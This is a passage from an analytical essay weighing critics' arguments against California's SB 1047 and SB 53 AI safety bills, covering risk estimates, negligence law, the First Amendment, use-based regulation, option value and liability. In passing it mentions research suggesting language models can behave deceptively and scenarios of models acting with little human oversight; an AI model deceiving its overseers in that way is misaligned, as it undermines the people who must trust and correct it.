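The objection is stronger when it is aimed at the developers. NetChoice complained that the bill's concern with "hypothetical risks" required them to "gaze into a crystal ball" and see decades ahead. This exaggerates the requirement, which was to assess a particular model before release and keep checking it afterwards. Ball argued more carefully in Hyperdimensional that developers can roughly predict a model's scores on standard tests before training it, but that models often have particular abilities nobody predicted. James Broughel,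 writing in Forbes, granted that the science of making AI behave as intended is immature and that a system might act harmfully despite the most rigorous assessment. He concluded that the assessments would not prevent much.

All of these writers saw uncertainty as a reason for restraint, while supporters of the bill saw it as a reason for caution. Which side is right depends on what is uncertain. Uncertainty about whether a safeguard works counts against making it compulsory, but uncertainty about what a model can do counts in favor of finding out before release. Broughel's doubts are mostly about safeguards. Greenhut's are about the technology itself, which he called "almost unknowingly complex", with dangers "we have yet to fathom". If he could not predict what the technology would do, he could not be sure that the catastrophe was fictional.

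SB 53 addresses the lack of evidence by requiring companies to produce it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as starting with transparency in order to build an evidence base. The objection that the harms are unproven has much less force against such a law. The R Street Institute's column on SB 53 relied partly on other objections, such as the exposure of trade secrets and the burden of compliance.

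### Robots, deepfakes and what lies between

To show what sensible people worry about, Greenhut quoted Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a master's degree in AI. Obernolte had written that the real risks were deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion, "rather than an army of robots with red laser eyes". The line comes from his 2023 essay on the role of Congress, published in The Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine, before SB 1047 existed. He had used much the same image that May in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023), which also mentioned a nuclear apocalypse started by sentient computers. In The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he went further and said that the things to guard against "do not include" the robot army.

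The contrast between robots with laser eyes and deepfakes leaves out most of what SB 1047 was about, such as a person using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Obernolte's reassurance that AI systems can "only do what we tell them to do" doesn't address these cases, because the harm comes from a model doing what a person tells it to do. Only the bill's provision on models acting with limited human oversight came close to his robot scenario, and it did not require the model to be conscious or to hate anyone.

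In July 2026 Obernolte introduced a federal bill that he said would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines that risk with the same thresholds as SB 53 and lists causes that include chemical and biological weapons. This list is close to the one Greenhut had cited him to oppose. The bill need not be a reversal, since the 2023 essay also granted that AI "poses serious risks", but it does show that the joke about robots had done little to settle whether catastrophic harms are hypothetical.

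Ball's better-known phrase has a similar weakness. It comes from a short email that Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He wrote that the bill referred to models that autonomously commit crimes causing "tens of millions in damage" and to weights that "escape" from data centers, which he called "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The bill's figure was $500 million, which Ball himself had quoted in February. The bill's February text listed the "escape" of weights from a developer's custody as a security failure, alongside theft and accidental release. This had already happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet.

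An op-ed on Fox News rightly argued that policymakers should not use fictional scenarios as reasons to regulate, but SB 1047's definitions did not depend on any film. A scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against the scenario.

### Costs, benefits and a forecast of slow growth

Suppose a law costs C a year, a disaster would do damage L, its yearly probability is p, and the law would prevent a fraction r of such disasters. The law is worth having if

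p × r × L > C.

In an invented example, the law costs $50 million a year and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster. For a $500 million cyberattack, the smallest the bill counted, it would break even only if such an attack were otherwise certain every year, which strongly favors the skeptics. For a pandemic that killed a million people, valued at $10 million a life, it would break even at a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000. The claim that the bill had costs without benefits therefore requires either a very low probability of disaster (p) or a reason to think the law's chance of preventing one (r) is close to zero. Broughel made an argument about r, while Greenhut wrote that the benefits were "hard to imagine" without estimating p or r.

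Riley's figures measure AI's economic effects, not the likelihood of catastrophic harm. He observed that AI had not cured cancer or doubled the human lifespan, and he cited Acemoglu's forecast that over a decade it would profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and add roughly 1 percent to the global economy. Acemoglu based the forecast on the view that models do not match human cognition and lack the tacit knowledge and context that real work draws on.

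This is a sound reply to people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, and perhaps an indirect reply to fears of superhuman AI, since a machine that can't do most office work is unlikely to seize power. But it puts no limit on misuse, because growth depends on what millions of firms find profitable on average, and an attack needs only one determined group to succeed once. One percent of the world economy is about $1 trillion, some two thousand times the damage that would have made a cyberattack a critical harm, so Acemoglu could be exactly right about growth even in a decade with several such attacks. Ball, who expects AI to raise output a great deal, made the converse point on 80,000 Hours that higher GDP would not show that things had gone well for people.

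### Impossible, improbable or unproven

"Hypothetical" can mean that a harm is impossible, improbable, or unproven, and the columns switch between these meanings. Calling a harm impossible requires an argument about what models can never do, while calling it improbable requires at least a rough estimate and a reason for it. "Unproven" is the easiest claim to defend, but it gives the least support to the case against the bills, because a harm can be unproven and still likely. The eight groups went from "no real-world examples" to "no existential threat" within two sentences, which changed their claim from unproven to something close to impossible.

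The table sorts the main writers by what their words commit them to.

| Writer | Commitment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhut, 2024 | Improbable ("far-fetched"), often worded as impossible ("fictional") | The veto letter; no estimate of his own |
| NetChoice and seven other groups, 2024 | Mass casualties unproven; extinction ruled out | No past case; models do not learn independently |
| Obernolte, 2023 | Robot takeover ruled out; AI-assisted weapons not discussed | Software does what people tell it to do |
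| Rinehart, 2024 | Unproven ("highly contested") | Disagreement over the threat |
| Ball, 2024 | Unproven | Safety advocates had issued the same warnings about earlier models |
| Ball, 2025 | Rogue AI improbable; misuse real | An AI seeking power would gain more from business than from violence |
| Riley, 2024 or later | Large economic effects improbable | Acemoglu's forecast |
| City Journal, 2025 | Rapid progress improbable | The remaining research problems are the hardest |

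Ball's remark that safety advocates had said the same about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 is a reason for doubt, because a run of false alarms should lower trust in the people who raise them. It is weaker evidence about the next model, which will be more capable. Ball also changed his view in response to evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047's last amendments had left him only moderately opposed, and that his remaining opposition came partly from being less confident than its supporters about the exact nature of the risks. Within about a month OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He concluded that AI abilities would grow quickly, which was one of his reasons for supporting SB 53.

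Outside the columns, Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, argued most clearly that catastrophe was improbable. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview from September 2024, he called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" because people were confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. His reasoning is open to dispute, and new models can provide evidence for or against it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made a more modest claim. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), its vice president Daniel Castro said that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation".

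Elsewhere, columnists offered ridicule instead of any estimate of the risk. From the New World called the Center for AI Safety, whose sister group sponsored SB 1047, an "extremist organization" and a "doomersayer" non-profit, and warned of rule by "unelected decels" (people who want to slow technology down). It later described a published scenario of AI-made bioweapons as grounded in "severe mental illness". Neither these insults nor Greenhut's joke that the kill switch was "like an easy button" helps a reader judge how likely the warnings are to be right. Broughel made a real objection to the kill switch, which was that putting one on a system that runs the electricity grid gives hackers something to attack. Engineers can assess that risk, and they may have to, because a Democrat and a Republican in Congress have since proposed a federal shutdown requirement, according to the Office of Rep.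 Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

It was possible to oppose AI regulation without laughing at warnings of catastrophe. Some of the White House press corps laughed when a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?* considered a pause a costly mistake but "saw nothing to chuckle at".

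## The argument that SB 1047 was bad law even if the danger is real

Will Rinehart's case against SB 1047 hardly depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expected a catastrophe could accept most of his objections and ask for a better bill. He asked readers to consider the bill from the viewpoints of a cautious company lawyer, a judge ruling on whether it was lawful, and an official keen to push the limits of the law. He built the case during 2024, first in a March essay on whether the government could lawfully pause AI development and then in his Dispatch columns.

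### A dozen conversations

Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, the August column, sorted his conversations with people worried about AI into four fault lines:

1. Washington and San Francisco have different cultures. People in Washington argue about regulation and litigation, while people in San Francisco argue about risk and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).
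2. Existential risk motivated nearly everyone he met, and most had a definite date in mind for human-level AI.
3. Many assumed that a fast jump from human-level to superhuman AI would make disaster likely. Rinehart was unconvinced, and wanted people to define "doom" before they gave it a probability.
4. They wanted to "get ahead of" the technology, while he thought that holding back had costs of its own.

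The first of these mattered most to Rinehart. Only one person he met knew that AI regulation might raise First Amendment problems, and that person had learned it from his work. He also searched the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular with AI safety researchers, for the main court cases and found none.

This may well be right about the people he met, but it was less fair to the wider debate. By August, law professors had been arguing over the same cases for months on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and had already published answers to his constitutional claim.

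### Reasonable care and the $10 trillion precaution

SB 1047's central duty was reasonable care, and Rinehart objected that such standards are "notoriously tricky to define in the law". To show where this one might lead, he quoted an online commenter who had applied a formula from negligence law. It comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A careful party must take a precaution if

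B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss.

The commenter first supposed that AI could destroy everything of value. That makes L infinite, so a developer would have to spend without limit. The commenter then capped L at $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and set P at 10 percent:

0.1 × $100 trillion = $10 trillion.

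By this reasoning, the law would require any precaution costing less than $10 trillion. Rinehart agreed that this was absurd and said it was the result of trying to mandate these ideas.

The mistake is in P. Multiplying 10 percent by $100 trillion gives the whole expected loss, and a precaution is worth that much only if it removes the whole risk. What counts is how far it lowers the probability. If the chance of disaster is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, the test becomes

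B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

| Loss | Cut in probability | Most the formula would require |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 10 percentage points, to zero | $10 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 0.001 percentage points | $1 billion |
| $500 million, the smallest cyberattack in the bill | 1 percentage point | $5 million |
| Any finite loss | None | Nothing |

A billion dollars is still ten times the training cost at which SB 1047 began to apply, so the corrected formula is still demanding for anyone who accepts the commenter's figures. But the result depends heavily on those figures. People who put the chance of doom at 10 percent usually mean the risk from all AI, built by every developer over many years, whereas a court would look at one company's model. The commenter also admitted that a real lawsuit would follow something smaller, such as a cyberattack, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

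Rinehart's example fails, but his complaint about vagueness still holds. In 2024 no test could show that a safeguard had cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or even by one point, so a developer could not have used the formula to calculate an answer.

Supporters replied that this problem arises throughout the law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document from their side, called reasonable care "an extremely common legal standard" and said everyone already owes such care under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. California has long had this rule. *AB 3172 (Lowenthal)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a social media bill, describes a general duty of "ordinary care and skill". A developer whose carelessness helped someone commit a massacre might therefore have faced a negligence suit even without SB 1047.

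Developers had no precedent to show them what reasonable care meant, because no court had decided a case about a frontier model. Drivers, by contrast, have a fair idea of what careful driving means because courts have decided so many crash cases. In Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast recorded after the veto, Dean Ball said that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for models advancing so fast, or when a model had "materially enabled" a harm. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, added that researchers did not yet know which tests would give a developer the information it needed. But Ball granted that the August amendments had helped, since courts could compare one company's published safety plan with another's. Under the California Legislature's final text, judges would also have weighed how rigorously a developer had investigated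 and documented its model's risks.

Like the free-market writers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, found the bill vague. Its March letter (EFF, 2024) pointed out that the bill defined a safety incident using the phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". The legislature later dropped the phrase but kept the fourth category of critical harm, other harms of "comparable severity", although EFF had asked who would make the comparison and by what measure.

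### Safety protocols without expert consensus

Rinehart also objected that SB 1047 imposed safety protocols on which experts did not agree. The objection is partly right. Developers would have written their own protocols, but all would have needed a way to test for dangerous abilities, and the science of such tests was still new.

The objection had more force in May. Rinehart wrote in a column that month, which AEI reposted, that developers would have to implement all the guidance that the Frontier Model Division issued for covered models. The final text only required them to "consider" guidance from state and federal bodies, along with industry best practice. Rinehart overlooked this difference when he told readers in September that the requirements had not substantially changed.

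In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines and what developers already said they did. If so, the bill would mostly have made voluntary promises legally binding. This addresses the worry about burden better than the worry about consensus, because a practice can be common in an industry before anyone has shown that it works.

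### Agencies that stretch their powers

Rinehart aimed his argument about agencies at Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two bloggers he admires who supported SB 1047. Alexander had written that the same bill could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it. Rinehart replied that good intentions offer little protection, because a well-meaning agency can also stretch its authority. For two decades, the Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly been in court over how it interprets its powers. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under a statute about drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court stopped it in 2000, which shows that courts can restrain an agency, though in this case it took about four years.

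An earlier version of SB 1047 required companies selling access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned unlawful discrimination in access. Mowshowitz had wondered why anyone would ban what was already illegal. Rinehart saw the section as the beginnings of rate regulation, in which the state polices what companies charge, and was reminded of the decades of fighting over telephone pricing. The legislature removed the section.

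By the final vote, the bill gave an agency much less room to expand its powers. The Government Operations Agency could reset the computing thresholds, write binding rules for audits and issue voluntary guidance, all subject to the board's approval. Rinehart noted that recent Supreme Court decisions had curbed agencies somewhat, but those decisions may limit a California agency less than he suggested. The main one, from June 2024, ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and California's courts follow their own rules for state agencies.

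The attorney general had more discretion than the agency. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* imagined a governor who sees an offensive image online and phones the attorney general to demand the shutdown of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. Such a case would most likely have relied on the "comparable severity" clause, and a judge would have had to accept that the harm from an image was about as grave as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general would probably have lost, though a company might still have feared the lawsuit.

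### Whether a model is speech

Rinehart's constitutional claim rests on an argument by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution and on two old encryption cases. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024), the March essay, quotes Villasenor's view that there is a "good (though untested) argument" for a First Amendment right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data. In the two cases, *Bernstein v. United States* and *Junger v. Daley*, programmers challenged limits on exporting encryption software, and appeals courts treated source code as speech.

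He grew more confident without adding much evidence. In May he made the same argument and cited the same cases, but now wrote that much of SB 1047 was "probably illegal". By August he thought the bill would probably not survive in court. In September he added that a compulsory kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment", without explaining how.

*Bernstein* is a shakier precedent than his account implies. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) explains that the appeals court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then settled. The opinion has influenced other judges but has no legal force. It also covered only source code, which programmers write partly for one another to read, whereas even an expert cannot read a model's weights. And in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order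 against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, returned to the subject in June with two colleagues, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they called the First Amendment case against SB 1047 "quite weak", although they disagreed with one another about whether the bill was good policy. They argued that nobody writes a model's weights and that its answers are not a message from its maker, who may know nothing about the topic. Courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, they said, which upholds a law if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary. They thought that even the earlier version of the bill they were writing about would pass this test. They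 added that a law against AI systems criticizing the government would rightly fail.

The best case on Rinehart's side came from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, published in July 2024. Earlier that month, the Supreme Court had indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case brought by the trade association that organized the veto letter, that the First Amendment protects social media companies' choices about what to show. Paradis applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers choose the writing that goes into a language model much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. People can't read the raw data in a model, but they can't read the raw data on a CD either, and the music on it is protected. On this view,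 a law aimed at a model's size or release must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

SB 1047 covered models based on their size, so Paradis's argument would have been a serious problem for it. But he conceded that laws involving national security sometimes survive strict scrutiny, and that the government could probably ban AI systems from producing instructions for crimes such as murder for hire. Preventing mass casualties is among the most compelling interests a state can have. The power to seek an injunction before a model's release might have been the hardest provision to defend, since courts are especially wary of orders that stop speech in advance.

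The First Amendment question is still open and now concerns laws lighter than SB 1047. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argued that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The same month, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported a court's finding that AB 2013, a California law requiring disclosures about training data, probably does not violate the First Amendment. Musk's company has appealed. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which impose the kind of transparency rules that several of SB 1047's critics preferred, because a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak.

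Ball wants courts to protect the creation and use of frontier AI, but he dismisses the old argument that code is speech. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a 2026 post in which Ball called for lawyers to move beyond "'code is speech' copium" ("copium" is slang for a comforting delusion).

### Customer records and the Stored Communications Act

Rinehart took his claim that SB 1047 violated the Stored Communications Act from Kevin Bankston, a specialist in technology law, who wrote that the bill's "know your customer" rules "appear to violate" the act. That 1986 federal law limits when companies that carry or store people's data may give customer information to the government. Rinehart explained that the government generally needs a subpoena or a court order to get that kind of information.

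The dispute is over one clause, in which Bankston had found a real ambiguity. Computing companies had to give the attorney general, on request, "appropriate records of actions taken" under the rules, including their policies and procedures, but it was unclear whether those records included customers' details. The committee's staff thought so in June, when their summary said that companies would keep customers' identifying information and internet addresses for seven years and provide them on request. The supporters' summary of the August text says that companies need not hand over the customer records themselves. Yet EFF had quoted the same key words in March, so this part of the clause had barely changed.

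Rinehart's most specific legal objection was that SB 1047's rules on customer records conflicted with federal law. This was unlikely to invalidate the whole bill, because SB 1047 did not apply where federal law pre-empted it. A judge who found a conflict could have required a subpoena for customer records and left the rest of the bill alone. One sentence in the bill could also have fixed the problem. The final text let computing companies ask business customers for corporate contact details instead of a named person's.

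### Bailey's case for the veto

In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) focused on policy and timing and said little about law. He granted "legitimate concerns around risks on the frontier," cited research suggesting that models can behave deceptively, and wrote that even their creators struggle to understand how they work. He concluded that legislators should put research first, because a law passed too early would slow drug discovery and the treatment of rare diseases, and some of that delay would lead to deaths.

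A safety law that slows such work does impose those costs, but Bailey did not show that SB 1047 would have slowed it. He also compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing car makers for accidents. Car makers are liable when a defective design injures people, and they have had to meet federal safety standards since the 1960s. SB 1047 was closer to those rules than to a law that penalized car makers for every crash.

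Bailey thought that a more measured conversation was replacing talk of catastrophe, and noted that discussions around that autumn's United Nations General Assembly had been free of apocalyptic rhetoric. This is evidence about the mood among officials, but we can learn little from it about the models.

Bailey's forecast was more accurate than his analogy. He asked for greater transparency and for more agreement among developers, researchers and policymakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how Newsom's veto led to an expert working group, whose report emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. SB 53, the transparency law that followed within a year, is close to what Bailey wanted. It is less clear whether the veto made policy safer, because California ended up with more safety rules than it had in October 2024 but lighter ones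 than SB 1047 would have imposed.

### What they would have done about the risk

Rinehart neither denied nor fully accepted catastrophic risk. In August he sided with the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific vision of the distant future, including doom, is unlikely. But Rinehart also wrote that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". This judgment about which risks are worth taking would hold even if the danger were real.

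Whether lower mortality could justify a risk of extinction depends on how large the risk is. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. A 1 percent chance of extinction therefore means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in sixteen months, and a technology that cured enough disease might save more lives than that. A 20 percent chance is equivalent to nearly 27 years of deaths. Neither figure counts people not yet born. Rinehart gave no number for the risk, so it is hard to tell whether he would accept a risk that most people would refuse.

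He was also vague about remedies. In May he said he would scrap most of SB 1047 and promised to explain in the coming months how to reassure "AI doomsayers". His August and September columns contain no such plan, beyond a preference for voluntary federal testing and the view that Washington should handle any truly dangerous models.

The lawyers and analysts on the podcast went further. Rozenshtein put his probability of doom at perhaps 5 percent and called this "still a big problem". Ball agreed that the risks were serious and suggested keeping three ideas from SB 1047: published safety plans, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Frazier wanted a hotline for safety warnings from AI companies' employees. Some members of Congress had opposed the bill because they thought AI was a federal matter, and he challenged them to "prove it" by passing something themselves.

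## The argument for regulating uses of AI instead of models

Many of the columnists thought the law should regulate what people do with AI models rather than the models themselves. The idea comes largely from Adam Thierer, who developed it a decade before SB 1047. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) wrote that the central question in technology policy is whether inventors must get officials' approval before releasing something new. Under the precautionary principle, as he defined it, they must first prove that the invention will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, which he favored as the default, anyone may experiment, people who want a restriction must make the case for it, and society deals with any problems later. He also preferred the common law, which judges develop case by case, to permits from a regulator.

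His main evidence was the internet. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Officials opened the network to business around 1990, and web browsers, online shops and search engines soon followed. The people who wrote the rule could not have known what it was preventing, because nobody had invented those things yet. This is good evidence that restrictions can block benefits nobody foresees. It is less useful for judging technologies that might kill many people, since nobody feared that the commercial internet would.

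Thierer attacked the precautionary principle in its strictest form. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a Technology Liberation Front blog post that applies his argument to AI, quotes the classic version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement. That statement recommends precautions even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect, which is a weaker demand than proof that no harm can occur. In The Dispatch's *How Gun-Shy Legislators Could Hamper AI*, however, Rinehart quoted a Hawaii bill that invoked the principle by name and called for "affirmative proof of safety" from developers. He cited Thierer's reply that nobody can prove any technology perfectly safe in advance. That objection applies to the Hawaii bill but only partly to SB 1047, because a developer can take reasonable care and still have an imperfect model.

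### The case for targeting uses

The day after Newsom's veto, Thierer argued in R Street's commentary that the law should address AI's "real-world outputs and system performance" and should not limit a system's capabilities.

The best argument for regulating uses instead of models is that a general-purpose model has many uses. A model that can explain how viruses spread may help thousands of students and vaccine researchers for every person who wants to use it for harm. Restricting the model affects all of them, while a law against making biological weapons affects only the person who means harm.

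Existing law also covers much of what people fear from AI. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* gives the example of a job candidate rejected because of his race. He suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm, so a law against discrimination does not need to mention AI. Rinehart expected AI's problems to differ by industry and wanted to rely on agencies' existing powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority to protect consumers and the highway safety agency's authority over product recalls.

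Regulating uses also helps with Dean Ball's worry that early laws lock in assumptions about a changing technology. A law against fraud, for example, does not become outdated when developers change how they train models. Thierer argues that people learn which safeguards work mainly through trial and error, so a ban prevents the experience that regulators would need to write better rules.

The argument is persuasive for deepfakes, fraud and biased hiring. Legislators would gain little by approaching those problems through the computing power behind a model. The argument is weaker for catastrophic harms, partly because of the examples its defenders chose. R Street praised the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration for regulating particular uses of AI, but both agencies run permission systems. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers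 in it, and the FDA approves a drug before a company can sell it.

Thierer had already written in Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019) that large aircraft and medicines deserve greater scrutiny because they could fail catastrophically. He also thought governments were right to restrict uranium and bazookas, though not to ban new AI for fear of a "Terminator scenario". Limits on uranium restrict a capability, since they bind even people who only want to generate electricity. So Thierer accepts that law may sometimes control a dangerous capability in advance. He and SB 1047's supporters disagree about whether a frontier model is enough like uranium or an airliner to justify doing so for AI.

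He would ban a technology outright only if its risk were highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. A technology with a 5 percent chance of killing a million people would fail the first condition, although few people would want to wait and see. SB 1047 did not ban frontier models, so it is fairer to compare the bill with his views on permits, which he was more willing to accept than bans. But he never explained how likely a catastrophe must be before requiring a permit makes sense.

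Thierer (2023) did not deny the risk. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he allowed that precaution may be necessary for particular applications with serious risks, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. He also warned that sweeping controls could create existential risks of their own by depriving people of technologies that would protect them. James Broughel, who also wants rules for each application, conceded more in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. He wrote that long-term existential risks would probably require "special and potentially more aggressive solutions".

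### The economics of waiting

In that June 2024 column, Rinehart tried to make an economic case against precaution. He began with a result that favors it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. A government considering a dam in a wild valley, for example, can still build it next year if it waits, but it cannot restore the valley if it builds now and regrets it. Waiting keeps both choices open while people learn more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict such an activity to some extent, even if no one is unusually afraid of risk.

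Rinehart then wrote that "Robert K. Dixit" and Robert Pindyck had added a significant caveat in 1994, that putting off a decision also has a cost. He concluded that precaution means losing some innovation. He got Dixit's first name wrong (it is Avinash) and, more importantly, misdescribed the book. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck 1994) stresses that most business investments are irreversible, so a firm can benefit from waiting for better information. A company considering whether to build a factory is in much the same position as the government with its valley.

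Anthony Fisher, the co-author of the 1974 paper, argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Traeger showed in *What's the Option?* (2013) that they measure different quantities, but both attach a value to postponing an irreversible step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher wrote in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the 1974 result holds "even when there is a cost to waiting", at least for all-or-nothing decisions. Economists have disagreed about how widely it holds when the choice is one of degree.

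Rinehart would have done better to cite a later paper. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) identifies two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Permanent damage is a reason to regulate early. But regulation can also impose costs that cannot be recovered, such as spending on equipment that a company must install, and these are a reason to wait.

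In Pindyck's example, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favors adopting it now, by $500 million. But waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollutant is would be $87 million better than adopting it now. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, adopting the policy now is $162 million better than waiting.

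Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty about the damage, with the same average, strengthened the case for waiting. This helps the columnists' argument, but it depends on the fact that damage from pollution builds up slowly, so a government that gets bad news in year ten can still prevent later damage. With an engineered pandemic, a government might not learn of the danger until the pandemic had begun.

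### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model now or test it for a year first. The model would bring $50 million a year in benefits. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do $300 million of damage for each year it is available. A year of either use or testing would show everyone whether it is dangerous, and the example ends after two years.

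In the first year, an immediate release is worth

$50 million − (0.1 × $300 million) = $20 million

on average. If the developer can withdraw a dangerous model, the second year is worth 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million, because the model stays in use only if it is safe. If the developer cannot withdraw it, the second year is worth another $20 million. Testing first brings nothing in the first year and $45 million in the second.

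| | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model | $65 million | $45 million |
| Developer cannot withdraw the model | $40 million | $45 million |

Immediate release has a positive expected value in both rows, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if nobody can withdraw the model, testing first is better by $5 million, even after the $20 million cost of delay. That $5 million is the kind of option value that Dixit and Pindyck measure. Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of what the developer learns while waiting. Here that is $25 million, because a delayed release is worth $45 million with the test results and only $20 million without them.

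The columnists' best reply is based on that last figure. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if waiting cannot resolve the uncertainty. If a year of testing taught the developer nothing, immediate release would be better in both rows. Thierer's belief that people learn mainly from use is therefore central to his case, and anyone who wants tests before release has to show that the tests are informative.

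A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can learn from how customers use the model and still shut off access. Ramakrishnan, in a law review article on liability for AI models, treats staged and structured access as alternatives to fully closed or open release. The economics supports extra care when a developer publishes the weights, but it doesn't settle whether regulation is good or bad in general.

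### Penalties after a catastrophe

If the law does not restrict models in advance, it has to rely on penalties after someone misuses them. Prison deters most fraudsters, but it may not deter someone planning mass murder who expects to die. The remaining option is to make the developer pay.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains the two main ways to hold AI developers liable for harm. Negligence requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for certain harms however careful it was. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. A strictly liable company would have to consider both questions, since it would pay either way. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier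 AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability because they are dangerous even when done carefully.

Neither rule works well when the damage is greater than the company can pay. Take another invented case, in which a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

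The company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by adopting it. A legislature could require insurance, which would make more money available to victims, but that is also a rule imposed before any harm. Liability would give the same company the right incentive to prevent a $500 million cyberattack, because it could pay for the damage in full, but the case for relying on penalties weakens as the damage grows beyond what the company can pay.

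Open-weight models raise a separate problem because no court can retrieve every copy of their published weights. Rinehart listed product recalls among the tools regulators already had, but recalls work for cars because a manufacturer can find the owners and repair the fault. A judge could still make the developer of a dangerous model pay, or stop it from releasing its next one, but people could keep using the dangerous model.

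### Columnists who opposed liability too

The August amendment limited SB 1047's fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, though the bill's other duties still applied in advance. Anyone who wants the law to act only after harm should have welcomed the change, but it seems to have done little to win over the columnists.

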